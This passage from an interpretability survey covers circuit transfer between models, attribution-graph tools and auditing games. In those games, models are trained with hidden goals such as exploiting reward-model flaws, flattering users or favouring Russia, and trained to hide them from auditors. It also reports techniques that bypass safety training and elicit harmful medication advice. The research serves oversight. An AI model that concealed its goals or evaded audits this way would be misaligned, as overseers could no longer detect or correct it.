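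In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) compared how two separately trained code models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, process 58 Python constructs and 57 Rust constructs. Programming languages suit this kind of comparison because their grammar provides the list of concepts in advance.

For each construct, such as a `for` loop, Wilam wrote one set of prompts that use it as code and another where the same word appears only in a comment, a string or a variable name. A neuron counted as active if its value in the MLP output exceeded 0.5 in either direction. If U is the set of neurons active on all the prompts with the real construct, and V the set active on all the others, then

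concept fraction = (neurons in U but not in V) / (neurons in U)

If U has 100 neurons and 80 of them are also in V, the fraction missing from V is 0.2. Wilam calls these sets circuits, but they leave out the causal links between neurons that a circuit normally includes.

Largely the same constructs had the highest fractions in both models, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. Average fractions were two to three times higher for Rust than for Python in both models, which Wilam attributes to Rust's stricter syntax.

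The processing happens at different layers in Qwen and DeepSeek. The fraction peaked around layer 19 for Python and 17 for Rust in Qwen, but at layers 6 and 7 for both languages in DeepSeek. The sets of neurons also grew differently. For six simple Python constructs, including `import` and `break`, Qwen had a burst of active neurons at layers 2 and 3, while DeepSeek had almost none until layers 10 to 12.

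Wilam concludes that a list of concepts from one model is a useful starting point for another, but that anyone who inspects or edits a particular layer has to find the right layer again in the new model. This advice is sensible, but the measured gap between the layers may be partly an artefact of using the same activity threshold, 0.5, for both models, because typical activation sizes can differ between models and layers. And if DeepSeek's sets are nearly empty before layer 10, its peaks at layers 6 and 7 must depend on very few neurons, at least for those six constructs.

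Only one of the four combinations, Qwen with Python, has causal evidence. There, disabling the neurons specific to a construct had the expected effect by a clear margin for `import`, `try`, `while` and `assert`, and by a narrow margin for two more constructs. The test failed for `break` because disabling the same number of random neurons did more damage. The agreement between the two models is therefore about which neurons are active, and Wilam hasn't shown that those neurons have the same effect in both.

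### Why the same representation can have different effects

A circuit depends on the later layers that read a feature as well as on the feature itself. Suppose models A and B have identical activations at some layer, with one number h that measures how harmful a request is. Their later layers turn this into a refusal score, and each model refuses if the score is positive:

score in A = 3h − 1

score in B = −1

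For a harmful request with h = 1, model A gets a score of 2 and refuses, while B gets −1 and answers. The activations would be identical by any measure of similarity, and a probe or dictionary would transfer perfectly. But removing the harmfulness direction would stop A from refusing and have no effect on B. A base model that can recognise harmful requests but never learned to refuse them would behave like B.

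The differences between real models are less clear-cut, but SharedSAE's output scores correlated at only 0.48 between models, which suggests that the same thing happens with many shared latents.

### Moving steering vectors

Steering is the simplest intervention to transfer. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) mapped steering vectors from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to the 9-billion-parameter one and used them to change the larger model's output. In one example, without steering, the larger model completed a sentence with a remark about a new religion and a quotation about people's fear of change. When steered with the smaller model's vector for dogs, it wrote about a dog-catcher and fleas instead.

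They explain this by supposing that all models with the same tokeniser and training data draw on one universal space of features. If u is the combination of features in a text, then leaving out offsets, the two models' activations are

x_S = P_S u and x_T = P_T u

where the matrices P_S and P_T reduce u to the widths of the smaller and larger model. The map from one to the other first estimates u from x_S and then applies P_T. This works exactly only if the smaller model keeps everything about u that the larger one represents. Suppose u has three coordinates, the smaller model keeps the first two, and the larger one keeps all three. Then the map can transfer a steering vector for either of the first two, but has no way to produce one for the third.

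The explanation also assumes that both models use the same features with the same strength on each text. As support, Bello and colleagues report that a linear map fits the decoder directions of a Gemma 2 2B dictionary to those of a 9B dictionary better than it fits random matrices. The steering results are stronger evidence than this comparison, which pairs latents by their number in each dictionary even though dictionaries normally list latents in an arbitrary order.

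When Chen and colleagues moved language vectors between these two sizes of Gemma, the German vector worked but the Czech one never did. So steering can transfer within a model family, but success with one concept is weak evidence that another will transfer. It also isn't evidence of a shared circuit, because steering the larger model towards dogs can work through whatever connections that model happens to have.

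### Replacing one model's activations with another's

A much more demanding test requires one model to reason with another model's activations. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, tried this with Pythia-160M as the sender and Pythia-410M as the receiver. The test set had 396 questions, each with a passage of context, that required combining several facts. The two models share a tokeniser, so their activations line up token by token. They chose the layers in advance, about two-thirds of the way through each model, and transferred activations from layer 8 of the sender to layer 16 of the receiver.

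They scaled the receiver's activations to length 1, then fitted a linear map between the two layers. The map fit very well by the usual measures, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 and 88% of the variance explained. They then gave the receiver the full question and context, and either added the translated activations to the receiver's own or used them as replacements.

The researchers also tested ordinary communication between models through text. The sender wrote a text based on the context, and the receiver answered the question from that text. An answer counted as correct if it contained the right word or phrase anywhere.

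| Condition | Correct |
|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 8.8% |
| Text written by the sender | 8.3% |
| Small amount of translated activation added | 9.3% |
| Translated and original activations blended | 4.9% |
| Activations replaced | 0.3% |
| Activations replaced, after correcting their length | 0.8% |
| Receiver's own activations put back | 8.8% |
| Activations replaced by random vectors of normal length | 0.0% |
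| Translated activations from a different question | 0.6% |

Adding a small amount made no clear difference. The gain over the receiver alone was 0.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 1.3), which isn't surprising because the scale of the addition was only 0.01. Replacing the activations left the receiver almost unable to answer. Putting the receiver's own activations back changed nothing, so the procedure itself wasn't at fault.

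Zhang and Xin identify two causes: the translated vectors had the wrong length and the wrong direction. Their average length was 0.85, compared with 68.7 for the receiver's own activations, because Zhang and Xin had fitted the map to vectors of length 1. Correcting the length barely helped, so they attribute most of the damage to errors in direction. Even a cosine similarity of 0.97 leaves an error at right angles to the true activation that is about 23% as long as the activation. If most of each activation is common to all texts, an error of that size can easily hide what is specific to one question. Translated activations from the wrong question did about as badly as those from the right one, which fits this explanation.

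The experiment couldn't have shown much benefit even with a better map. The receiver got only 35 of 396 questions right on its own, text from the sender didn't help either, and the sender was a smaller model reading the same prompt. The results are much stronger evidence that this map damages the receiver than that activations can't carry reasoning between models.

Chen and colleagues had more success when they switched from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium halfway through the computation. The combination predicted text about as well as GPT-2 small alone. They fitted their map to activations at their original scale, with an offset, and measured ordinary text prediction instead of answers to hard questions. On the Universal Activation Bus, a receiving model could also continue from a translated activation, but it mostly made its own usual prediction. Steering is easier than any of these because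 it changes one broad direction and leaves the rest of the receiver's activation unchanged.

### Agreement before and after a decision

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, asked whether models with similar representations also reason alike. They ran 16 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. They measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA). If X and Y contain two models' activations, with one row per problem and the average subtracted from each column, then

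CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It equals 1 if one set of activations is a rotated and rescaled copy of the other.

The researchers divided each model at the first layer where a probe could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. Average similarity was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. In the middle layers, activations were more similar on problems where two models gave different answers (CKA of 0.951) than on problems where they gave the same one (0.906).

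Usama and Chang conclude that circuits for processing input, such as induction heads, should generalise across models, while circuits for reasoning in later layers probably won't. This is plausible, but they didn't compare any circuits. Their figures are also hard to reconcile, because they report a similarity of 0.274 for layers after the decision but elsewhere report 0.917 for deep layers.

A high CKA isn't good evidence of shared learning either. Untrained models with random weights scored 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for trained models in the same test. Much of the similarity therefore comes from the architecture and the input text.

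The researchers also tested whether models use the information they share. A probe trained to predict whether one model would answer correctly was right 66% of the time on other models, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the probe relied on changed only 5.5% of answers on problems that most of the models could solve. But a model can produce an answer without representing whether it will be right, so this result is weak evidence about features that are part of the reasoning itself.

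A more direct test would be to take a known reasoning circuit in one model, predict which parts of a second model perform the same function, and disable them. If the prediction is right, this should damage the behaviour more than disabling other parts of the same size and depth.

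## How much expert work circuit tracing takes and how much can be automated

Researchers have to find circuits before they can compare them between models, and finding them takes a lot of expert labour. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic for producing attribution graphs, which map how features led to one another and to the output on a single prompt. Software computes the graphs, but people still have to choose the prompt, interpret the parts of the graph and test whether their interpretation is right.

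### One prompt from start to finish

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

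The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder for the model. An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reconstruct the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, then

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here a(ℓ) holds the values of the latents at layer ℓ, ŷ(ℓ) is the reconstructed MLP output, E(ℓ) is the encoder, and D(j→ℓ) is the decoder from the latents at layer j to the output at layer ℓ. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on active latents. Someone has to choose the number of latents and the strength of the penalty. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million latents, about 235 of them active per token, and a normalised error of 21.7%.

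The transcoder then replaces the model's MLPs. On a small 18-layer model, the resulting model chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. To study one prompt, the researchers therefore add back whatever the transcoder missed at each layer and token, and show these corrections in the graph as error nodes. They also freeze the attention patterns and the scaling factors used in normalisation at their values on that prompt. The output then matches the original model's exactly, although the steps leading to it may still differ.

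As with ordinary transcoders, a latent's contribution to a later one is then its activation multiplied by a fixed weight. The contributions to a latent add up to its input before the threshold. Suppose a latent for Texas receives 3.0 from latents for Dallas, 0.5 from a latent for "state" and −0.2 from an error node. Its input is 3.3, mostly from the Dallas latents. The software calculates these contributions backwards from an output token the user picks, in this case "Austin".

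Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the software next prunes the graph. For each node, it multiplies the link strengths along every path to the output, adds the results to get the node's influence, and then removes the least influential nodes. The user chooses how much to remove. The table shows the effect of pruning on one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from remaining nodes other than error nodes.

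| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The researchers then have to interpret the remaining nodes. They read texts that activate each latent, label it, and group latents with similar roles into a supernode. On the Dallas prompt, the supernodes include "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin", where "say" marks latents that promote a particular output. One latent in the Texas group responds to text about law and government in Texas. The legal part doesn't matter on this prompt but might on another, where the same grouping could be wrong.

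Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human labels more reliable. They also tried to cluster the latents automatically, by decoder direction or by their links in the graph, but found no method that produced all the groupings they needed. People also mislabel latents. In a study of addition, the researchers thought a latent represented sums that end in 5, when it actually represented adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. They discovered the error only because they could check the latent on every two-digit sum, which isn't possible for something like refusal.

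The finished diagram for the Dallas prompt has a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". It also has direct links from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use both routes.

The last step is to test the diagram on the original model. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the Dallas latents, the Texas latents weakened, the "say a capital" latents hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "say a capital" latents made it give answers that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas latents with California latents from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the intermediate step is real, especially since the researchers fixed their labels and groups before running the tests.

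The tests also require someone to decide which groups to change, how strongly, and over which layers. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried a range of layers and used the one with the largest effect. This is a reasonable way to find out whether an effect exists, but it tends to exaggerate the effect's size.

### When the graph doesn't explain the answer

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even the published examples, which come from that quarter, capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

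Some graphs fail because of error nodes. In one case, a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, which have no inputs and no readable meaning, so the researchers couldn't trace what had set off the refusal. The prompt was probably too different from the text used to train the transcoder. This is a concern for audits, since auditors have good reason to try strange prompts.

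Freezing the attention patterns causes a failure that is harder to notice. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt", and an induction head supplies "Sally" again. The graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" promoted "Sally" in the output, not how the model found it. Similarly, on a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph attributes the answer "B" to a latent for tokens that follow "(b)", but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. All the labels in such a graph could be right, so a non-specialist might take it for a full explanation. In later work, Kamath and colleagues (2025) trace attention through interactions between features.

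The graphs also omit inactive latents, which sometimes matter. Haiku has latents for being unable to answer a question, and familiar names suppress them. The researchers found this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". They had to suspect that familiarity mattered before they could choose that comparison.

Each graph describes one prompt, and it is hard to tell how far the result generalises. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them, even though a person might label many of the latents "say 'during'". They also examined the weights between latents, which are the same for every prompt. This worked well for addition, but in general many strong weights connect latents that are never active together and so have no effect.

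An intervention can also have different effects in the graph and in the original model. One layer after the intervention, the two sets of effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. Lindsey and colleagues think the approach could eventually help with safety audits, but they warn that its present form could easily miss the computation that matters.

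### The estimate of two hours per prompt

The figure of about two hours for an experienced user comes from a YouTube podcast by Neuronpedia, which hosts many of these graphs. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) gives one to two researcher-hours for annotating a graph fully, citing *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Both figures look like practitioners' estimates rather than timings of a group of users, so they are only a rough guide.

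At two hours each, 100 prompts would take 200 hours, or five working weeks. If only a quarter of them gave a satisfying account, and the failures took as long as the successes, each success would cost

2 hours / 0.25 = 8 hours

This leaves out training the transcoder. It also assumes an experienced user. Lindsey and colleagues say their interface is fairly complex and takes time to learn.

### Open tools and the models they cover

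In May 2025, Anthropic released software that lets other people make attribution graphs (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library as part of a fellowship at the company, and Decode Research built it into Neuronpedia. Users can generate a graph for their own prompt, group and label its nodes, and change the value of a latent to see how the output changes. The first examples used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.

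The library, *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), works only on models for which someone has trained transcoders. The package page for version 0.5.0 lists these:

| Model | Sizes | Transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2B | Ordinary and cross-layer |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | Ordinary and cross-layer |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B | Ordinary |
| GPT-OSS | 20B | Cross-layer |
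| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B, base and chat versions | Ordinary |

Most of the models have only ordinary transcoders, which tend to produce longer chains. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the average path from input to output had 3.7 links with ordinary transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer one. The graph from the ordinary transcoders had a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, each activating the next, and the cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to latents in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it hides any such chain the model really uses.

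The software requires little equipment. Neuronpedia runs in a browser, and the library's main tutorial runs on free cloud hardware. One demonstration applies the base model's transcoders to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, so users can study a fine-tuned model without training new transcoders. Reusing transcoders this way presumably has the same risks as reusing base-model SAEs, whose latents often respond differently after fine-tuning.

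This makes it easy to produce a graph for a supported model, but the user still has to interpret it. Several groups have tried to use a language model to interpret the graphs instead.

### Letting a language model group the latents

Patel and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to group latents in graphs of Gemma 2 2B made with ordinary transcoders, in work presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML. GPT-5 mini first describes each latent based on five passages that activate it and the tokens it most promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential latents into named groups, assigns the rest in batches of 50, and merges or drops groups. A graph with 40 to 80 latents costs about $0.05, and one with 585 costs about $0.60.

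They compared the results with 15 graphs annotated by people. They also gave a language model a description of each group of latents and tested it in two ways. In one test, the model had to pick the latent that belonged to the group out of ten, based on the latents' descriptions. In the other, it had to identify which five of ten passages activated a latent in the group.

| Who made the groups | Picked the right latent | Found the right passages |
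|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, 50 latents | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, 100 latents | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5 mini, all latents | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The first test favours GPT-5 mini because it uses descriptions of the latents, and GPT-5 mini formed its groups from descriptions. People can also group latents by what they do in the graph, even when the latents' descriptions differ. On the second test, which uses the passages themselves, GPT-5 mini and people do about equally well. Neither test checks whether the groups correctly explain how the traced model reached its answer.

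The capitals test comes closer to this. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. GPT-5 mini found a group of latents for the right state or country in 97 of them. In two others, the graph contained such latents but GPT-5 mini didn't group them, and in the last, the graph contained none. Suppressing the groups lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling their activity raised it.

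But GPT-5 mini's input also included the question and Gemma's three most likely answers. Since Dallas is in Texas, it could predict that there should be a Texas group and look for one. The test therefore shows that it can find an expected step, which is much easier than discovering an unexpected one. When Patel and colleagues tried arithmetic, where the mechanism is less obvious, the labels were too coarse to capture the known structure. The method ignores each latent's location in the model and the links between latents, both of which human analysts use.

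They also tried a search without a known answer. They annotated 1,000 graphs for snippets from Wikipedia, had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each one was, and read the top ten themselves. Two seemed worth reporting. In one, Gemma completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and latents for rivers were active although the prompt didn't mention water. The model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River", which suggests it had been planning to name a river. At $0.05 to $0.60 per graph, annotating all 1,000 would cost $50 to $600, while doing it by hand would take about 2,000 hours. Nobody knows how many interesting graphs the ratings missed, so the search is useful for finding research topics but can't show that a model has no problem.

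*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) instead groups latents by how they respond to new prompts. For the Dallas example, a language model suggests concepts such as "Texas" and "capital", and a person checks the list. The software then runs short test prompts about each concept and groups latents with similar responses. These prompts show how each latent responds to relevant text, which a few passages from a general corpus may not. However, the method still depends on a person or model guessing the steps in advance, because a concept that isn't on the list gets no test prompts. It also needs transcoders for the model being studied.

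### Tracing neurons instead of latents

Building circuits from a model's own neurons would remove the need to train transcoders for each new model. Researchers mostly abandoned neurons because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and two colleagues at the research organisation Transluce argue that researchers abandoned them too early.

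Arora and colleagues made two changes to earlier methods. Previous comparisons had used the MLP's output, which mixes the neurons' values together, but they used the values before mixing. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also used a different method, RelP, to estimate each neuron's effect. RelP treats the model as linear around the current prompt and needs only one backward pass.

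The main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model has to continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has". The score is how strongly it prefers the correct verb. To measure whether a circuit is sufficient, one sets everything outside it to its average value:

faithfulness = (score with circuit only − score with no circuit) / (original score − score with no circuit)

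If the original score is 5, the score with everything set to its average is 1, and the circuit alone scores 4.6, then the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9. A circuit of about 200 neurons had a faithfulness close to 1, about the same as a circuit of similar size made from Llama Scope SAE latents.

Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders clearly beat neurons, but their comparison differed from Arora and colleagues' in two ways. Ameisen and colleagues kept only neurons above an activation threshold, while Arora and colleagues selected neurons by their estimated effect on the output. Arora and colleagues also compared neurons with SAEs rather than with cross-layer transcoders. Neurons may be as sparse as transcoder latents, but neither study shows whether they are. Even a small circuit can be hard to interpret if its neurons each have several meanings.

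For the Dallas question, they traced 257 important neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and picked out by hand 23 that had meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude, and for five of the six, changing the group changed the model's answer in the expected way. In most of 50 similar questions, changing the strength of a single neuron was enough to make the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

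This is encouraging evidence that the same steps recur in an unrelated model. But the researchers already knew the six groups when they chose 23 of the 257 neurons, which made a match more likely. Some of the neurons' descriptions also fit their groups only loosely. The "Dallas" group includes a neuron that mainly responds to Houston, and the "say Austin" group includes one for words ending in "un". The study also relied on existing descriptions of Llama's neurons, so a model without transcoders may still need descriptions of its neurons.

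### Automating the neuron circuits with ADAG

The same team then automated the interpretation. ADAG, which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, introduce, runs on a set of related prompts and needs neither transcoders nor existing descriptions. For each neuron, it calculates how much of its activation comes from each word in the prompt, and how much it raises or lowers each of the likely next tokens. It groups neurons that are similar in both respects, using the score

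similarity = 2ac / (a + c)

where a is the similarity of their inputs and c the similarity of their effects, with negative values set to zero. For example, two neurons with a = 0.9 and c = 0.3 score 0.45. If they have opposite effects, c is zero and so is the score, which helps to keep them apart. With 16 groups, only 0.1% of the pairs within groups had entirely opposite effects, compared with 14 to 20% for standard clustering methods.

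Language models then write several descriptions of each group and test how well each one predicts the group's measured inputs and effects. Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with an expert's, using eight groups that people had already made for the Dallas circuit. On inputs, the expert averaged 0.78 and the automatic descriptions 0.77, where 1 is a perfect score. On effects, the expert averaged 0.65 and the automatic descriptions 0.81. However, the comparison included only one expert, and the automatic system kept the best of 20 attempts for each group.

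ADAG found sensible groups for the Dallas question. The model normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Disabling the group labelled "capital city first token" changed the top answer to "Texas". Disabling the "Dallas Texas" group lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Disabling most of the other groups had little effect.

A second test used a behaviour whose internal cause wasn't known. Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) had found a prompt that gets Llama 3.1 8B to recommend taking several leftover pills at once, and measured how often 150 rewordings of it worked. ADAG formed 20 groups from these prompts. The table shows how often the model gave harmful advice when Arora and colleagues disabled a group or doubled its activity. Without either change, the rate was 28%.

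| Group label | Disabled | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The first two results are impressive. One group responds to the word "pills" and suppresses the harmful advice, while the other responds to "ridiculous", the user's complaint about earlier advice, and makes it more likely. But two of the other groups have the opposite effect from what their labels suggest. Disabling "medication safety deflection" stopped the harmful advice entirely, and disabling "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled its rate. Arora and colleagues also think the group labelled "urgent medication reminders" mostly handles following instructions in general. The groups are evidently useful for controlling the model, but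 a user who relied on the labels without running the interventions would often be misled.

ADAG is the easiest of these systems to apply to a new model, and the team also ran it on Qwen3 32B, which is larger than any model in the circuit-tracer list. Someone still has to supply prompts that show the behaviour and choose the number of groups. Like Anthropic's method, ADAG holds attention patterns fixed, so it can miss the same kinds of steps. The language models that describe the groups' inputs were trained for models with Llama 3's tokeniser, so using ADAG on models with other tokenisers may require some adaptation.

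### Asking questions about a graph

*Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues) goes further by letting the user ask a question in ordinary language, such as whether irrelevant features are driving a prediction. Several AI agents follow links through an attribution graph and can change latents to test an idea, so the user doesn't have to read the graph. The agents need no extra training, but they need transcoders for the target model.

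Tan and colleagues tested the system on three tasks: detecting irrelevant features that a probe relies on, uncovering something a model had been fine-tuned to keep secret, and finding interventions that make a model ignore its safety training. On all three, it matched or outperformed task-specific methods that don't use the graph. Where it only matched them, a simpler method would have been enough.

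In each of these tasks, the researchers told the system what kind of thing to look for and could check whether it had succeeded. Someone also has to write instructions for each type of task and choose which tools the agents can use. This is far less work than interpreting every graph by hand, but it requires an expert to anticipate the kind of problem a model might have.

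## Whether people and AI agents can find problems in a model they do not know

Labels and graphs are useful to an auditor only if they lead to correct conclusions about the model. Researchers test this with auditing games. A red team trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and a blue team tries to identify it with the tools, information and time the rules allow. Because the red team knows the answer, researchers can compare how often the blue team is right with and without a particular tool.

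The same games could in principle show whether untrained people do as well with a tool as specialists do, but so far the players have mostly been researchers and AI agents.

### The first game and its replication

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), four teams of people investigated a model with a secret goal. The goal was to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. For example, if the model believed that reward models favour recipes with chocolate, it would add chocolate where it didn't belong. It had also learned to conceal this goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the goal.

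Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that the SAE in that game had been trained on the documents that taught the model about the flaws. It was a dedicated dictionary with unusually relevant training data, so the result isn't evidence that dictionaries transfer. Neither of these later accounts describes the teams' access, skill or time, or how much the dictionary added to reading the training data and questioning the model, so the three wins can't be credited to the dictionary.

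The replication is more relevant to transfer. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on the same documents, which describe 52 flaws, and then trained it not to reveal its goal. After that, it almost never disclosed the goal, even when questioned by an automated system that already had this information.

Two tricks from the original game also failed in the replication. In one, the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. In the other, the model continues a passage about "the assistant" in the third person. These exposed information about the flaws in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original model, but both rates were close to zero in the replication. Even 1.2% can be enough for an auditor, since 1,000 samples would contain about 12 leaks.

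The researchers then tried a published SAE made for the original Llama, without training it further. They added up each latent's activity on the token that introduces the assistant's turn and examined the 20 most active latents. One was also active on the training documents about the flaws and wherever the model exploited a flaw, such as by recommending films for no reason or writing whole numbers with decimal places.

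The transferred dictionary contained a useful latent, but in the original Llama that latent responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, and to some text about machine learning. Someone relying on a label from the original model would probably have overlooked it. Sheshadri and colleagues recognised its importance because they already knew what the model was hiding, and they say they don't know whether it would have helped a team that didn't.

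### AI agents as auditors

Games with human auditors are hard to repeat. People can play each game only once without knowing the answer, their skill varies, and there are too few experts for reliable statistics. An AI agent can start from the same position many times, so researchers can measure how much a tool changes its success rate.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that chats with a model, searches its training data and uses interpretability tools. It solved the game from Marks and colleagues in 13% of runs. Its main weakness was fixating on an early hypothesis. The success rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many parallel runs.

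The combined result suggests that finding the answer isn't the only difficulty. If runs were independent, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is

1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 75%

Someone still has to tell the correct report from the wrong ones, and a non-specialist with ten conflicting reports would have the same problem.

Anthropic found that using interpretability tools and searching the training data were both key to winning. This is better evidence for interpretability than the human result, but an outside auditor often can't search a model's training data. Anthropic also warns that the agents sometimes fail in ways that people wouldn't, such as losing track of a long investigation, so a tool that helps one may not help the other.

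A second agent looked for problems more broadly by holding many conversations with each model. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

### Which tools helped in AuditBench

AuditBench uses 56 test models instead of one. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they trained two models on chat transcripts that demonstrate it and two on documents that describe it. They then trained all the models not to confess. One model in each pair was trained only on example answers that reveal nothing, while the other had stronger training that also penalised revealing answers.

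The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat freely with the target and use one extra tool. It had to write 10 predictions after producing 25,000 tokens, and a run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour. Each tool had 16 runs on every model, or 896 in total.

Black-box tools only change how the agent prompts the model, while white-box tools read or alter the model's activations. The black-box techniques are prefilling (writing the first words of the model's answer), having the model write the user's next message, and having it continue plain text outside the chat format. In the versions with generated prompts, another language model writes a varied set of inputs for the technique and returns all the outputs.

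| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Any of the three black-box techniques, used directly | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| User messages with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Plain text with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated questioner | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three techniques added nothing until another model generated the prompts. The agent needed somebody else to work out how to use them well. This is encouraging for non-specialists in one respect, because designers can build that knowledge into the tool.

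The five white-box tools were SAEs, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer directly into predicted tokens. Their average effect depended on how the target model had been trained.

| Source of the behaviour | Training against confession | Change in success from white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
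| Transcripts | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Each row covers 14 models, so the gains and losses nearly cancel. On average, an agent with a white-box tool did about as well as one that could only chat. Among the tools, activation oracles and one kind of steering were the strongest, while SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of target.

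The SAE result is evidence about transfer because this dictionary, too, was made for Llama before the behaviours were added. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it on 50 general prompts, took the 50 most active latents at each token, and used a language model to discard positions where the latents had no common theme. They needed several rounds of development to arrive at this procedure because the raw output was too long and noisy for the agent. The experiment doesn't show whether a dictionary trained on each target would have done better.

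The SAE clearly helped in one case. Some of the models criticise proposals to regulate AI when a user mentions specific legislation. On one of them, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, where latents for AI governance and for criticism of government led it to ask about policy. But the agent found it in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

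Black-box tools also have limits. On the hardest group of models, which learned their behaviours from transcripts and had stronger training against confession, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. *How to train your model organism* (2026) gives a likely reason. In its tests on models with planted clinical biases, black-box audits succeeded more often when a model's written reasoning mentioned the bias, with a rank correlation of 0.79. Biases that do not appear in the written reasoning are harder for these audits to find, and they are also the cases where an auditor would most want a tool that reads activations.

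*Introspection Adapters* (2026) instead trains models to report the behaviours they have learned. With this method, AuditBench's investigator succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best white-box method. The lead may be smaller than this, because AuditBench itself reports 58% for its best black-box tool.

### Evidence that the auditor doesn't use

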